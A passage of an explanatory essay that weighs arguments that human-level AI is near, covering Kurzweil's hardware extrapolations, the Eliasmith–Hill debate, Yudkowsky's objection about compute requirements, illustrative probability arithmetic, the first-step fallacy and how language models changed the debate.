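# Arguments that human-level AI is near from brain mapping, faster processors and better algorithms: how strong they are

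## The argument and the ideas it uses

Since the 1980s, some engineers and scientists have argued that human-level AI, meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is at most a few decades away. They point to three kinds of progress. Processors are approaching the computing power of the human brain, brain mapping is revealing the brain's structure, and researchers are identifying the algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, that make intelligent behavior possible. If all three continue, they argue, people will soon have a machine fast enough to do what a brain does and know how to program it.

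The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in the 1980s from a calculation of the brain's computing power, and the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith has since offered his own version. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who specializes in pattern recognition, particularly speech recognition, has made the fullest case, in books and essays over more than thirty years.

### Kurzweil's version

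The other arguments rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process with feedback. Engineers use the tools of one generation to build the next, so progress multiplies by some factor each year, whereas most people expect it to add a fixed amount. Any particular method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to plateau by 2019. Under the law, when one method reaches its plateau, another replaces it and overall growth continues, as it did when computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

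In Kurzweil's model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design the next ones. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets N, total spending on computing, grow exponentially too, so that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The growth rate itself then keeps rising, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

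As evidence Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time of the essay. The curve that Kurzweil matched to the data gives, for $1,000 in year y,

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second.

That works out to a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The equations include nothing that would slow the growth, such as a physical limit or a delay between one technology running out and the next arriving, so the forecast depends on a successor arriving on time. Kurzweil expects one because a new technology has already replaced an exhausted one at least four times.

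To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needs a target, which he estimates from the brain's wiring. When neurons, the brain's signaling cells, fire, they send electrical pulses down fibers. The fibers' endings release chemicals that act on other neurons at junctions called synapses. Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, and gets 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. These inputs are rough, and Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher who compared brains with artificial networks in a blog post, puts the number of synapses at about ten trillion, a tenth of what Kurzweil's figures imply.

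Kurzweil argues that such disagreements hardly matter, because with one doubling a year, an estimate that is too low by a factor of a thousand delays the date by only ten years. Engineers usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second, whereas Kurzweil counts events at synapses. Kurzweil treats the two measures as interchangeable when comparing the brain with an IBM supercomputer.

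On these figures, supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020, though the curve in the same essay shows $1,000 of computing reaching that level nearer to 2023. The projection also assumes that machines will use hardware specialized for neural-network calculations, at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary processors. Kurzweil estimates that without such hardware the dates would be about six years later.

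Kurzweil says that hardware of the right capacity is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence, and that somebody still has to supply what the essay calls the software of intelligence. His argument relies heavily on hardware, but the brain-mapping premise belongs to the software half, which critics often leave out. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reposted a 2005 review that treats Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to the whole argument.

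In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil gives a "specific game plan" for deriving the software from the brain: scan brains in ever finer detail, model the several hundred regions one by one, and use the models to guide programming. Kurzweil does not assume that programs improve as fast as chips, estimating in the same essay that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. The plan relies on brain scanning, whose speed and cost-effectiveness Kurzweil also describes as doubling every year. The main example is a model of the brain's auditory regions by the engineer Lloyd Watts. When used as the front end of a speech-recognition system, the model could pick out one speaker against background sounds, which earlier systems could not do.

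Kurzweil also thinks the job is manageable because the brain's initial design is compact. A full scan of one brain would fill thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that specifies the initial design holds only about a billion, and perhaps a hundred million without the repetition. He concludes that researchers should not need to copy every connection to understand how a region works. The argument is fair for the starting design but weaker for the adult brain, whose complexity, on Kurzweil's own account, grows more than ten-million-fold through contact with the world. A commenter on a forum post, *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, adds that DNA is like a program in a very complicated language, the human body. Someone who doesn't know the language can learn little from the program, even if it is short.

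Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that supercomputers would have the power needed for human-level AI by the end of the 2000s, and personal computers by the end of the 2010s. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. Kurzweil's final date has barely changed since a 1999 book. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long a functioning artificial brain would take, Kurzweil replied, "I've consistently said 2029." In 2024 Kurzweil told the radio program Science Friday that the prediction stood, though it would probably come true sooner.

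The predictions for 2029 agree more on the date than on what should happen by then. The interview is about an artificial brain, and the books are about a conversation test. The 2001 essay includes musical aptitude, creativity, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion among the human abilities a machine must match. A machine could pass a text-based test and still be unable to cross a room. Kurzweil thinks passing a demanding version of the test would require nearly all the other abilities that matter, but this is a claim about the test, and hardware trends are not evidence for or against it.

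### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Kurzweil often calls the goal "strong AI," which causes confusion because the philosopher John Searle introduced the term for something different. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined strong AI as the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things, and weak AI as the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The written answers look like a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

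Philosophers have disputed that conclusion ever since, but it does not count against a forecast like Kurzweil's, because Searle accepts the machine's performance and denies only that it has a mind. In the forecasting debate, "strong AI" means human-level AI and refers only to abilities, so a person could accept Searle's argument in full and still expect such a machine by 2029.

### An inductive argument

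In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives the example that if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates has to be mortal. In an inductive argument, true premises only make the conclusion probable. LibreTexts' *Inductive Strength* defines such an argument as strong if its conclusion is unlikely to be false when its premises are true. The case that human-level AI is near is inductive, so a critic does not refute it by describing a possible way for it to fail. Its defenders also need more than accurate graphs, since every graph could be accurate and the conclusion still improbable.

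The argument starts with a trend, which is a pattern in past measurements, such as the falling doubling times of those 49 machines. An extrapolation continues the pattern past the last measurement, say from 2001 to 2020. The argument also needs a linking premise, which authors often leave unstated, that human-level AI will result if these trends continue. Anyone can check a trend against the records, and check an extrapolation by waiting. The linking premise is harder to test because charts of processor speed and scanner resolution don't measure intelligence.

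Kurzweil comes close to stating the link in 2005 when he says that once computers have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence, they can be expected to pass the Turing test. This is hard to deny, since a machine with the right hardware and software would be intelligent almost by definition. The main uncertainty is in the earlier assumption that better brain scans will lead to the right software, and on schedule.

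Extrapolation is also open to doubt because it is inductive. UBC Wiki's *Course:Phil150/inductivearguments* points out that most inductive arguments assume that what has held so far will continue to hold. Their strength depends on how many cases they draw on and whether those cases are representative. In the forum review of Kurzweil, the reviewer suspects that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit the law and left out the many that do not. Commenters give nuclear power, drug discovery, construction costs and the clock speed of computer chips as examples that do not fit, and one notes that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976.

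Others in the same discussion partly defend Kurzweil. They reply that whole economies and individual technologies often grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, at least for long stretches. They also argue that clock speed is the wrong measure, because Kurzweil tracks computation per dollar.

The list seriously weakens the idea of a general law of technology. It weakens the forecast about AI much less, because that forecast requires continued growth in computing and brain science but not faster airplanes. Without a general law to rely on, though, Kurzweil has to defend each of those trends on its own record.

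### Three routes to human-level AI

"Mapping the brain will lead to human-level AI" can describe quite different projects, and they need different things to go right.

One route to human-level AI is to copy a brain. This is usually called whole brain emulation, a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. It would start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Kurzweil also wants the concentrations of signaling chemicals at each synapse, and he predicted in 2001 that complete maps of all relevant features of the human brain would be feasible by the third decade of this century. The builders would not have to understand thought. If they correctly model how neurons and synapses behave locally, the copy should have the brain's higher abilities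 too. But they would need an enormous quantity of data about a single brain.

Another route is to learn principles from the brain and build something that uses them. Kurzweil mainly has this route in mind, and calls it the most compelling way to master the software of intelligence. Engineers would not need to map every connection. They would also need less computing power, because a model that captures what a brain region does can leave out much of what its cells do. Kurzweil, citing Moravec among others, puts the saving at about a thousandfold. But this route depends on understanding how the brain works, so even a very detailed map would be of little help if nobody could interpret it.

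The remaining possibility is to engineer intelligence without studying the brain in any detail. Progress in brain mapping is then almost irrelevant, because the brain is used only as proof that intelligence is physically possible and perhaps as a rough guide to the computing power needed. Kurzweil has never ruled this out, and says in the Edge essay that reverse engineering is not "the only route" to strong AI. The 2001 essay suggests training large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature. At the time, Kurzweil gave this idea one paragraph, compared with several pages on brain scanning.

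A faster microscope is evidence that human-level AI is near if the plan is to copy a brain, but barely counts as evidence if a network will be trained on books instead. Faster processors help every approach, though some need far more computing than others.

### Two senses of "identifying the algorithms"

The premise about algorithms is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that neuroscientists are finding the procedures that brains use, as Watts tried to do for hearing. It can also mean that computer scientists are finding better procedures for machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples. Someone making the argument can easily switch from one meaning to the other partway through.

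A neural network may learn to translate or to recognize faces even if its makers do not know how brains do either. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. In the simplest design, the unit switches on if the total passes a threshold. Training consists of running the network on examples and changing the weights a little each time to bring its output closer to the correct answer. Real neurons inspired the design, but only loosely. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls that researchers devised the method before they understood in detail how biological networks are organized. He counts among its main advantages that it can solve problems its builders do not understand. He still sees a connection to the brain and describes present-day networks as re-creating the powers of the neocortex,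 its outer layer, but a network could match those powers without showing how the neocortex produces them.

The strongest AI systems of December 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These systems are neural networks that gained their abilities through training, and nobody built them from a map of a brain.

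## Whether the conclusion follows from the three trends

Even if processors, brain maps and algorithms all keep improving as Kurzweil expects, it doesn't automatically follow that human-level AI is likely. In 2015 a neuroscientist and a philosopher debated in print whether it does. The philosopher wrote out the neuroscientist's argument in formal logic, which makes its weak step easy to find.

### Eliasmith's case and Hill's objection

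Chris Eliasmith is a neuroscientist whose laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada builds large models of the brain. His paper *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* predicts that machines will have human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years, for three reasons. First, methods for modeling the brain have matured. Researchers run systems with millions of simulated neurons, and Spaun, a model from his laboratory, performs eight perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks. Second, hardware is improving, especially neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and use far less power than ordinary processors. Third, the field has more funding than ever. The European Union announced a billion euros for the Human Brain Project in February 2013, the United States announced a brain initiative of similar size a month later, and Google bought eight robotics and AI companies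 around the end of that year.

Brain mapping matters less in Eliasmith's argument than in Kurzweil's plan. Eliasmith expects new data about the brain to help researchers decide which algorithms to pursue, but he doesn't think they need to understand the brain completely, just as engineers built aircraft without fully understanding birds.

The philosopher Daniela Hill wrote a commentary for the same collection. Hill, in *Future Games*, reduces the case to three statements:

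- T: People have developed sophisticated technology.
- B: People have developed biologically inspired hardware.
- M: People can build brain-like models and put them into artificial agents.

With → for "if … then," ¬ for "it is not the case that" and & for "and," Hill's version of the argument runs:

1. ¬(T → M). Technology alone does not lead to brain-like models.
2. M → (T & B). Anyone who can build such models has both the technology and the hardware.
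3. Therefore, (T & B) → M. Anyone who has both can build such models.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument moves from technology and hardware being necessary for brain-like models (line 2) to their being sufficient (line 3), with no justification for the change. Fuel and oxygen, for example, are necessary for a fire because it can't start without them. But they aren't sufficient, because a fire also needs heat. A woodshed has plenty of fuel and oxygen and is not on fire.

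A logician would show this by finding a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, since one such case makes an argument invalid. Suppose T and B are true and M is false, so that people have the technology and the hardware but still can't build the models. Then T → M is false, which makes line 1 true. Line 2 is also true because its first part, M, is false, and in standard logic an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Line 3 is false because its first part is true and its second part is false.

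The same check turns up a fault in the reconstruction. Line 1 denies T → M, which is false only when T is true and M is false, so taken literally it asserts that the technology exists and that nobody can build the models. Eliasmith said only that he was not convinced that bigger computers would be enough without new theory, which is a much weaker claim. Hill's formula also leaves out the funding, and her letter B stands for hardware, although she writes about discovering principles of how the brain works. A more careful formula would still have the gap between necessary and sufficient conditions. Hill makes the same point about money when she says that research needs it but that it does not guarantee relevant findings.

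Hill does not claim that Eliasmith meant to offer a proof, and she calls the reconstruction "virtual". Her main worry is that the crucial hurdle will be giving machines minds, rather than cognitive abilities, and that nobody has a convincing theoretical test for having a mind. Like Searle's argument, this does not count against a forecast about abilities.

### Eliasmith's reply

Hill calls the fallacy a *petitio principii*, or circular argument, in which the conclusion is already among the premises. Eliasmith correctly replies in *Mind Games* that Hill's own formula isn't circular, because the conclusion appears nowhere in the premises. It is a *non sequitur*, an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow. He adds that the two fallacies are equally embarrassing.

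He then gives a version without the fallacy, using the valid form *modus ponens* (if P, then Q; P; therefore Q). The first premise is that if there is a good theory and the technology to implement it, people can build an agent with a mind. The second is that there is a good and improving theory, and that the technology will exist within fifty years. The conclusion is that people will be able to build such an agent within fifty years.

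The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But it works only if "good" means the same thing in both places. If a good theory is one that is good enough to build a mind from, the linking premise (the opening "if" statement) is nearly true by definition, but it is very doubtful that anyone had such a theory in 2015. If a good theory is one that does well by the ordinary standards of neuroscience, there may well have been one, but it is no longer obvious that implementing it would produce a mind. Whichever meaning Eliasmith picks, one premise needs a lot more support. The linking premise is still the doubtful part of the argument, as it was before Hill and Eliasmith put it in symbols.

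Eliasmith says that most of his paper argues that the premises are plausible, but this is true mainly of the claim that the theory and technology are on their way. To support the step from the premises to the conclusion, he offers a short history. Critics correctly predicted that early AI, which manipulated symbols, would have trouble with perception, and that the neural networks of the 1980s would have trouble with planning and grammar. Eliasmith thought critics of statistical machine learning were probably also correct that huge amounts of data would not be enough. But as researchers combine what each approach got right, he finds it less and less obvious what could be missing.

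If people can't name a missing piece, that is some evidence that they have all the pieces, but not much, because they may not have built enough to find out. Eliasmith partly concedes this when he says that expecting to solve difficult problems of algorithms and integration is perhaps "the most fragile aspect" of the prediction.

Eliasmith also replies that logical analysis is the wrong tool, because he meant to show that the conclusion is likely, not that it follows necessarily. He describes his argument as something like a series of inferences to the best explanation. In such an inference, a person accepts whatever would best account for the facts, as a doctor does when working back from symptoms to a disease. He readily admits that all such inferences are fallacies by the standards of deductive logic. This is a fair defense against Hill, since nobody should dismiss an inductive argument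 for failing to be deductive. But inference to the best explanation suits claims about the present, such as the claim that Spaun performs its tasks because its design principles are roughly right. It doesn't suit forecasts, because a machine that doesn't exist yet can't explain anything we have observed. To get from a working model to a forecast, Eliasmith still has to extrapolate and say how likely the conclusion is if the premises are true.

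Events since 2015 have also complicated the link. Eliasmith doubted then that people could reach sophisticated cognition just by scaling up networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight. Language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, have since advanced a long way using that method. In GESDA's *Artificial Cognition*, a later contribution to a Swiss foundation's survey of emerging science, Eliasmith accepts that they are a significant step toward machines that reason and solve problems at human levels across many domains. He still thinks that combining them with techniques from large brain models is probably the key to overcoming their limits. The forecast may therefore be holding up better than the argument for it, because much of the progress came without the theory of biological cognition that Eliasmith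 thought would make the difference.

### Why a graph of computing power does not give a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, attacked the link more directly in 2021, in an imagined conversation with Hans Moravec set in 1988. Moravec had worked out when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power, and expected human-level AI at about that time, around 2010. Yudkowsky's objection is that the date depends on three things:

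- how much computing power is available in each year;
- how much people know in each year about cognition and algorithms;
- how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI with any given amount of knowledge.

Knowledge is much harder to measure than the available computing power, which anyone can graph. Yudkowsky says people know almost nothing about how knowledge relates to the computing power required.

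In symbols, let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the computing power that builders with knowledge K would need. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Available computing power rises as computers improve, while the amount needed for human-level AI falls as people learn to solve the problem with less computation. Yudkowsky concludes that the two will meet at some point, so it is reasonable to expect human-level AI eventually. But nobody can predict the year from the growth in available computing power alone, however smooth that growth is.

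Moravec's method in effect replaces R with a fixed number, the computing power of the brain. Kurzweil argues that if computing power doubles every year, even a thousandfold error in this number moves the date by only ten years. But if the true requirement could be a million times higher or lower than the estimate, the possible dates span forty years, and the forecast does little to show whether human-level AI is near.

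Yudkowsky goes further and denies that the figure for the brain's computation is even a rough estimate of R. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation in very different ways too, and that the comparison seems sensible only because people know so little about how either would use computation to produce intelligence.

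The energy comparison is clever but probably too strong, because computation is closer to what a brain is for than electrical power is. The imagined Moravec replies that evolution, which has no foresight, produced general intelligence with that much computing power, so human engineers with the same amount should not find it terribly hard. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, computers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders. This is a good objection to predicting a precise date, but it doesn't make hardware irrelevant. A commenter on a forum post, *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, suggests that if computers were stuck at the level of the 1970s, even the best algorithms people could find might be too demanding to experiment with, let alone use.

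The post itself criticizes forecasters who go straight from Moore's law to AI. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. Moravec at least mentioned software in 1977, but only to suppose that its development "keeps pace." The post asks what scale could measure both, and jokingly asks whether a particular computer game or spreadsheet corresponds to one generation of processor or another. Without such a scale, "keeps pace" has no clear meaning.

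One commenter argues that, given enough computing power, even existing algorithms would produce something like general intelligence. His example is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every program that could explain what it has observed. Others reply that hardware growth could never catch up with the number of possible programs, and arithmetic supports them. There are 2^n programs that are n bits long, so doubling a computer's speed lets it search programs only one bit longer in the same time. Thirty annual doublings would add thirty bits, or fewer than four characters of ordinary text. The commenter's general claim has held up better than his example, since training a neural network is not a search through every program, and larger networks with more data have become much more capable.

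Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had made a related objection in 2011, that understanding of the brain does not accelerate the way hardware does. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to people who expect a long wait. If we don't know how much computing power human-level AI requires, we can't use a shortage of computing power to prove that it is far away.

### An illustration: four conditions and a second route

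A forecast that needs several things to go right can be much weaker than any one of them. The numbers below are invented, and only show how the arithmetic works. Someone who expects human-level AI by a certain date from studying the brain might give these probabilities, each on the assumption that the conditions above it hold:

| Condition | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
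| Computing becomes cheap enough | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Brain maps become detailed enough | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Researchers find working principles in the maps | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Engineers combine the principles into a general system in time | 0.5 | 0.095 |

The forecaster is almost certain about cheap computing and gives every other condition at least a 40% chance, yet the combined probability is only about 10%. Even if more evidence about processors made cheap computing completely certain, the total would rise only from 9.5% to 10%. Raising the chance of finding working principles from 40% to 60% would lift it to about 14%. Supporters of the argument tend to have their best graphs for computing, the condition where more certainty would raise the total least.

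But the calculation covers only one route to human-level AI. Suppose engineers also have an independent 0.3 chance of reaching it by the same date by training networks without studying the brain. The probability that both routes fail is 0.905 × 0.7, or about 0.63, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.37. The second route contributes most of that. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of everything brain-based AI would require has therefore shown only that this route is unlikely, not that human-level AI is.

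The routes are not independent, because both need cheap computing. In this example, if the same 0.95 condition applies to both routes and nothing else connects them, the total falls only from 0.367 to 0.365. This dependence would matter more if the shared condition were doubtful.

Skeptics can also misuse the table by ignoring the words "on the assumption that the conditions above it hold." Good brain maps and good theories of the brain tend to come together, since each helps researchers with the other. Someone who estimates each probability separately and then multiplies them as if the conditions were independent will usually get an answer that is too low. If these four figures were separate estimates, the chance that all four conditions hold could be as high as 0.4, the smallest of them, depending on how much the conditions overlap.

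### An illustration: three pieces of evidence or one

Connections between the trends have the opposite effect when a person treats the trends as evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10% chance that human-level AI is near, or odds of 1 to 9. The person then learns of progress in processors, brain mapping and algorithms, and judges each report to be three times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it isn't.

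Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Three reports turn odds of 1 to 9 into 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. But if all three reports are effects of one cause, and are evidence only that this cause is at work, they count once. The odds then become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The same three reports can therefore leave the person fairly confident or fairly doubtful, depending on how much the reports overlap.

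Cheaper computing is an obvious candidate for the common cause. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, notes that deep neural networks, which have many layers, had existed since the 1970s. She attributes their rise after 2010 to fast parallel chips, huge collections of web data and better training methods. The chips and, in large part, the data come from cheaper computing. Researchers who map brains also need computers to store microscope images and trace neurons through them. Eliasmith reports that computer speed was the hardest limit on running models like Spaun, so faster machines would also show up as progress in modeling the brain. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts this kind of overlap, because under that law better computers speed up the work of everyone who uses them.

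The three trends overlap only partly. Better training methods come partly from new ideas, and a faster chip doesn't by itself help researchers slice brain tissue thinly or keep it intact under a microscope. If the report about processors multiplies the odds by three, and the other two, given the first, multiply them by 1.5 each, a person who started at 10% ends up at about 43%. The true figure lies between 25% and 75%, depending on how much of each advance would have happened without cheaper computing, which nobody has measured. Excitement about AI can also fund chips, brain research and machine learning all at once, as it seems to have done in 2013, so the three fields may advance together because investors and governments share one opinion.

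A factor of three may also be too high for processors. Companies make faster chips for phones, games and offices, and would do so whether or not human-level AI was close. Kurzweil's own graph shows computing growing exponentially since 1900, and nobody built human-level AI in that century, so growth alone is weak evidence that it is near. Seeing computers reach the power that human-level AI requires would tell us a lot if we knew how much that was, but Yudkowsky says nobody does.

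### The first-step fallacy

An older objection to the linking premise is that progress in one area may have nothing to do with general intelligence. It goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and mathematician who organized the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 and then lost faith in the project. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes what he called the fallacy of the first step. People see a computer do something badly that it couldn't do at all before, and assume that with patience it will soon do it well. Bar-Hillel thought the step from doing something badly to doing it well is usually much larger than the step from not doing it to doing it badly.

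In 1967 Bar-Hillel planned to illustrate this by saying that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may still play the rest badly. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented human with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told his audience that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT to play the program himself. It made each standard opening move within about a second until, on the tenth move, he deliberately chose one that experts would not recommend. The program calculated for about a minute and a half and then made such a terrible move that he was clearly going to win.

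Bar-Hillel was right about that program, but chess did not support his argument in the long run. Computers kept improving until one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Machine translation, the field he had given up on, also improved so much that Mitchell lists translating between hundreds of languages among the tasks that have turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Getting from poor results to good ones took decades in both fields, so it would have been fair to warn against impatience, but not to claim that the first steps led nowhere.

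In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied Bar-Hillel's phrase to a different mistake, the belief that AI researchers have been moving along a continuum toward real intelligence from the start, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress" (quoted by Mitchell). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress toward landing on the moon. A chess program may keep improving until it is the best player in the world and still bring nobody closer to a machine that can hold a conversation. The program that beat Kasparov is an example, since it could only play chess and, as Eliasmith remarks, its win taught researchers little about cognition.

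Mitchell listed this first among four fallacies that she thinks lead people to expect too much of AI. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Somebody had described each as a step toward much broader AI. Like Dreyfus, she expected the obstacle to be common sense, the background knowledge about the world that people use without noticing.

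She also explains how a machine can do well on a test without having the ability the test seems to measure. A network picks up whatever statistical patterns lead to correct answers, including patterns that have nothing to do with the subject. She has since described a network that researchers trained to recognize cancerous skin lesions from photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Its high accuracy on those photographs would be a bad guide to its performance in a clinic where doctors used rulers differently.

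The fallacy is real, but recognizing it only rules out an inference. It gives no reason to think that a particular advance will fail to extend. The monkey example is funny because everybody knows that climbing trees has nothing in common with building rockets, but whether current AI advances are equally unrelated to human-level AI is in dispute. To find out, one has to check whether systems that improve at one task also improve at others.

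### What language models have changed

In 2021 the evidence mostly supported Mitchell. AI's best-known successes were specialized programs, and one that played Go at a superhuman level couldn't summarize a news story. Language models have since made the objection much weaker. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, whose view in January 2026 was that "generality has been achieved." Sloan observes that earlier landmark systems, from the Perceptron of the 1950s to the protein-folding program AlphaFold, were all trained for a particular purpose. Language models were too, but their training produced something general.

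The training task is narrow. As Mitchell describes it in *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, the network receives text with the last word missing, and training raises the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. Repeating this over vast amounts of text gives the network a command of language, and further training teaches it to follow instructions, hold conversations, write code and work through mathematical problems.

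So training on one narrow task, predicting words, did lead to a very wide range of abilities. This doesn't prove that narrow skills generally extend to other areas, because the text covered so many subjects. To predict what people write about medicine, cooking, law and heartbreak, a network has to learn a great deal about all of these. Much of the breadth came from the text, and companies added more by training on particular skills. Training a network only on chess games, however many, would not have had the same effect.

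Putting GPT-3 on Mitchell's list now looks like a mistake. OpenAI developed later models from it, including the one behind the original ChatGPT, so the people who called it a step toward general intelligence were right. They also had better grounds than the admirers of Deep Blue. GPT-3 was not outstanding at any one task, but it could attempt a new one if a user described it or gave a few examples. That breadth is better evidence of such progress than superb performance in one area.

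An AI system can still be general without reaching human level. As Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, points out, the ChatGPT of November 2022 fell below human level in most ways but was clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not. AI's level of ability has also risen since then. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent." That conclusion depends heavily on the standards used. No human being is good at everything, so it seems unfair to require that of a machine before calling it intelligent. But a forecast of a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities requires more than general intelligence, so a system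 could be generally intelligent without fulfilling the forecast.

Mitchell still sees a large gap. In 2026 she accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She also accepts that text contains enormous amounts of information about the physical and social worlds, which makes common sense look like less of a barrier than it did in 2021. But the unevenness of the systems' abilities troubles her. A system that solves advanced problems may fail at an elementary one, or answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when somebody rewords it. This is usually called "jagged intelligence," a phrase that O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

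One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. The Yale Review also quotes Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and is not an AI skeptic, as saying in the fall of 2025 that these models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

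Results like Apple's date quickly, because a 2025 model's failure may be gone from its successors. Some of the suspicion that good scores reflect memory has also become harder to maintain. Mitchell mentions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier ones were in its training data. But memorization can't explain how AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, because nobody had written down the solutions before.

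Such successes don't resolve the complaint about unevenness, though. We can safely assume that a person who can prove a difficult theorem can also do simple arithmetic and follow a reworded question. Mitchell argues that a machine's success at one task is a much less reliable guide to its success at a similar one. We also can't infer much from success with text and code about the physical half of Eliasmith's prediction, which he thought would require better motors and touch sensors.

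In 2015, Hill suggested that "fragmented minds" might exist long before anyone built a complete artificial mind. They would have only some human cognitive functions but be strikingly better at them than any human. Leaving aside whether they are minds, this description fits the AI of 2026 better than Eliasmith's account of a gradual approach to human performance on nearly every measure at once. Today's systems have far more of these functions than Deep Blue had, and they acquired many of them through the same training. But we can't predict from the number they already have how soon they will acquire the rest.

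## Processor growth and estimates of the brain's computing power

These forecasts base their dates on hardware trends. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second it would take to match the brain, chooses a type of machine, such as a $1,000 computer, and uses past prices to estimate how quickly such machines get faster. The forecast date is the year when a machine of that type would reach the required speed.

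If the machine now performs C operations per second, its speed doubles every T years, and the brain's figure is B, the wait is

T × log₂(B ÷ C) years.

The time computers will take to match the brain's computing power is the number of doublings they need multiplied by the time each doubling takes. A machine with an eighth of the brain's power needs three doublings, which will take six years if each takes two. Sales records give fair estimates of current computing power and doubling time. The brain's computing power is much harder to estimate, and published values differ by a factor of more than a million.

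### Moravec's retina

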